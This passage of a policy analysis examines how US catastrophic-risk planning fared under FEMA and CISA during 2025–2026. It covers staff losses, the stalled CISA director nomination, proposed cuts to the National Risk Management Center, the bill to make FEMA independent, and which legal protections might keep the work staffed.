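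States also need to know what would still count as a federal disaster. *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026) found in September that states were unsure what support they could rely on. According to POLITICO reporting that Frank cites, President Trump denied aid in July to New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, all led by Democrats, although they met the federal requirements for tens of millions of dollars. The four governors asked him to reconsider.

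Presidents have always been free to refuse requests, and these sums are tiny compared with the cost of a catastrophe. But FEMA's plan for a long blackout depends on governors accepting that some areas will get generators before others. They are more likely to accept this if they believe officials ranked the areas by need.

### CISA without a director

CISA has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025, according to *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026). *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June the agency was preparing to hire hundreds of people after a year of layoffs, buyouts and restructuring, and that its head of infrastructure security was leaving for the White House cyber office.

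New hires can fill many of the technical jobs, but an analyst who has spent ten years learning which utilities will answer awkward questions about their transformers would be harder to replace. CISA's knowledge of how infrastructure fails depends heavily on such analysts, because companies share most of that information voluntarily.

In 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by nearly $500 million. It argued that the agency should return to defending federal networks and critical infrastructure, and that some of its offices duplicated other state and federal programs. It also accused CISA of censorship over its work on false information. Critics see a grudge behind the cuts, and Matishak describes the agency as a target of the president's anger because it had debunked his claims that the 2020 election was rigged. Both explanations could be partly true, but neither concerns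 how well CISA studied cascading failures.

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director in this presidential term. The first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026 after waiting months for the Senate. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February. In November, nearly 22 months after the last permanent director left, the president nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of the data company Palantir (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*).

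At his hearing on November 19, LoSapio promised to find the gaps that the cuts had left and give the senators an analysis of them, but he would not say that CISA needed more money. "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security," he said. Geller (2026), in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, found his answers too general to show how he would run the agency. LoSapio also denied that the January 6, 2021, assault on the Capitol was an attack, which Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told him was disqualifying.

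Senators Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, then planned holds on the nomination, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A hold delays a nomination but doesn't defeat it. The committee was not expected to vote until after Thanksgiving, which left only the last weeks of the session for a full Senate vote. Democrats take control of the chamber in January, and Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, one of the Democrats who questioned LoSapio, will chair the committee. If the Senate adjourns without confirming him, the president will probably have to resubmit the nomination to a less friendly majority.

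LoSapio described CISA to the senators as the cybersecurity version of 911, which is a good description of one thing the agency does. Hamilton's idea of FEMA is similar. If both agencies come to see themselves mainly as services to call in an emergency, DHS will have fewer people whose job is to think about emergencies before they happen.

CISA's plans are more encouraging than its leadership. Its October 2026 strategy includes a review of the agency's services and a sharper focus on threats to critical infrastructure. LoSapio also wants to involve the national laboratories, two of which built the government's models of how infrastructure fails. Even a director confirmed next month could drop any of these plans.

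### Money and posts at the risk center

In its 2025 proposal, the administration asked Congress to cut nearly three-quarters of the funding for the National Risk Management Center, CISA's unit for tracing how failures spread. Congress sets the center's funding and has often ignored such requests for other parts of DHS.

The budget Congress approves doesn't determine how many people do the work. A center funded for 100 analysts may have only 65 if some take buyouts and a hiring freeze stops the agency from replacing them. FEMA and CISA lost large numbers of staff in roughly this way, and officials didn't have to wait for Congress to approve a smaller budget.

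The center therefore faces two risks. A future Congress could grant the cut, or, more quickly, a CISA director could leave the center's posts empty or move its analysts to urgent cyber work. An appropriation alone wouldn't reduce the second risk, but Congress could do so by setting a minimum number of filled posts and requiring CISA to report the actual number every year.

### The bill to make FEMA independent

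The Fixing Emergency Management for Americans (FEMA) Act would remove FEMA from DHS, where it has been since 2003, and re-establish it as an independent, cabinet-level agency overseen directly by the president, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *H.R. 4669* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* records that the committee approved the bill by 57 votes to 3 in September 2025.

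Davidson (2026) reported in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* that by mid-July 2026 the House had not voted on the bill, and its sponsors, the committee's Republican chairman Sam Graves and its senior Democrat Rick Larsen, were trying to revive it. In May it had no companion bill in the Senate. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it by early January 2027.

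Supporters of the bill mostly talk about aid. *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that they testified at a July hearing that it would help survivors and local governments get aid more easily. For catastrophic risk, the bill's effect on DHS would matter more. The 2022 Act gives its duties jointly to the Secretary and the FEMA Administrator, which works tolerably well while the Administrator reports to the Secretary. If FEMA left DHS, the Secretary would still have to write an annex to plans that another agency maintained, and the head of that agency would have to lead the exercise.

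DHS would keep CISA, the policy office and the research center that RAND runs. It would lose the ten regional offices, the disaster fund, the power to pay other departments for help, and most of the work on weapons of mass destruction that Congress has just moved to FEMA, unless the bill returned some of that work to DHS. A coordinator based at DHS could still study a blackout but would have to ask another agency to deliver water to the people affected.

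An independent FEMA might itself be a candidate to coordinate work on catastrophic risk. Its Administrator would answer only to the president and would not compete with the border agencies for a Secretary's attention. But under Hamilton's definition the agency would focus little on the causes of disasters, and it would no longer share a department with the CISA analysts who understand how infrastructure fails. Congress could avoid much of the confusion by naming one lead for the 2022 Act in the bill that makes FEMA independent.

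Separating FEMA from DHS would take some work. A second bill, the *FEMA Independence Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), has separate sections on moving functions and staff, on the offices DHS would keep, and on homeland security grants. The move would probably occupy FEMA's leaders for a year or more, and nobody would be likely to start on the annex during that time.

FEMA's record as an independent agency is mixed. It was independent from its founding in 1979 until 2003, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 drew fierce criticism, and so did its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, after it had joined DHS.

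### Whether the trouble is with DHS

These two years could be read as disqualifying DHS. Immigration enforcement now dominates the department's budget and politics, which makes it a poor place for long-term work. The best evidence is the partial shutdown in 2026. Democrats in Congress had refused to fund the department without new limits on its immigration agents, and FEMA and CISA lost their regular funding along with the rest of the department. During a funding lapse, staff can keep doing work that protects life and property, but much long-range planning has to stop. A risk office at the Department of Energy or in the White House would have been outside that dispute.

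The other reading is that the work would have suffered wherever it was housed. The hiring freeze and the buyouts applied across the government. The federal personnel office, which has no homeland security role, shrank by 35 percent between December 2024 and March 2026, according to GAO. In the White House, the National Security Council's staff shrank sharply and the pandemic office lost nearly all of its staff. On this view, Congress should worry less about which department gets the work and more about protecting it in law.

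The second reading fits the evidence better, but its supporters tend to assume that a statute is enough. Several of the bodies in this story already had one:

| What the law provided | What happened |
|---|---|
| FEMA must remain a distinct body in DHS, and the Secretary may not significantly reduce its capability | FEMA survived, but lost 22 percent of its staff |
| An advisory council for FEMA's Administrator | The president dismissed every member |
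| A Senate-confirmed director for CISA | Nobody has held the post since January 2025 |
| An independent US Agency for International Development, one of the 2022 Act's partners | The administration dismantled it in 2025 |
| A first catastrophic-risk assessment by December 2023 | RAND's report came out ten months late |

The laws preserved names and duties better than they kept people in place, because a law can create a council or a director's post without filling it. FEMA's legal protection, which Congress passed after Katrina, probably helped defeat the plan to close the agency, and the ruling on its workforce also suggests that the protection mattered. The deadline for the assessment had some effect too, because the report did come out, though late, while the annex, which had no deadline, has never appeared.

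Foreign aid is a harder case for those who want independence, because the US Agency for International Development had its own legal standing outside any cabinet department and an administration determined to close it still did so. FEMA may have been safer because every member of Congress represents people who have needed it, while catastrophic-risk work has no such constituency.

The details of a protective law would therefore matter. Congress could set a deadline for the annex, require a minimum number of full-time staff, and bar the Secretary from lending them to other parts of DHS, since existing limits on moving FEMA's resources were evidently open to dispute. It could also have the office report its staffing directly to the committees, so that they would learn of an empty office within a year instead of in 2033. A fixed term for the office's head would help less, because presidents have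 fired FBI directors long before the end of their ten-year terms.

Multi-year funding may be the most useful protection, and the most specific to DHS, because it lets an office keep working when the department's yearly appropriation lapses. Congress gave DHS extra money of this kind in 2025. A catastrophic-risk staff of 30 people at $250,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year, or $75 million for a decade, which is less than the policy office spends in one year. But Congress rarely commits money for that long, and a later Congress could take back any unspent money.
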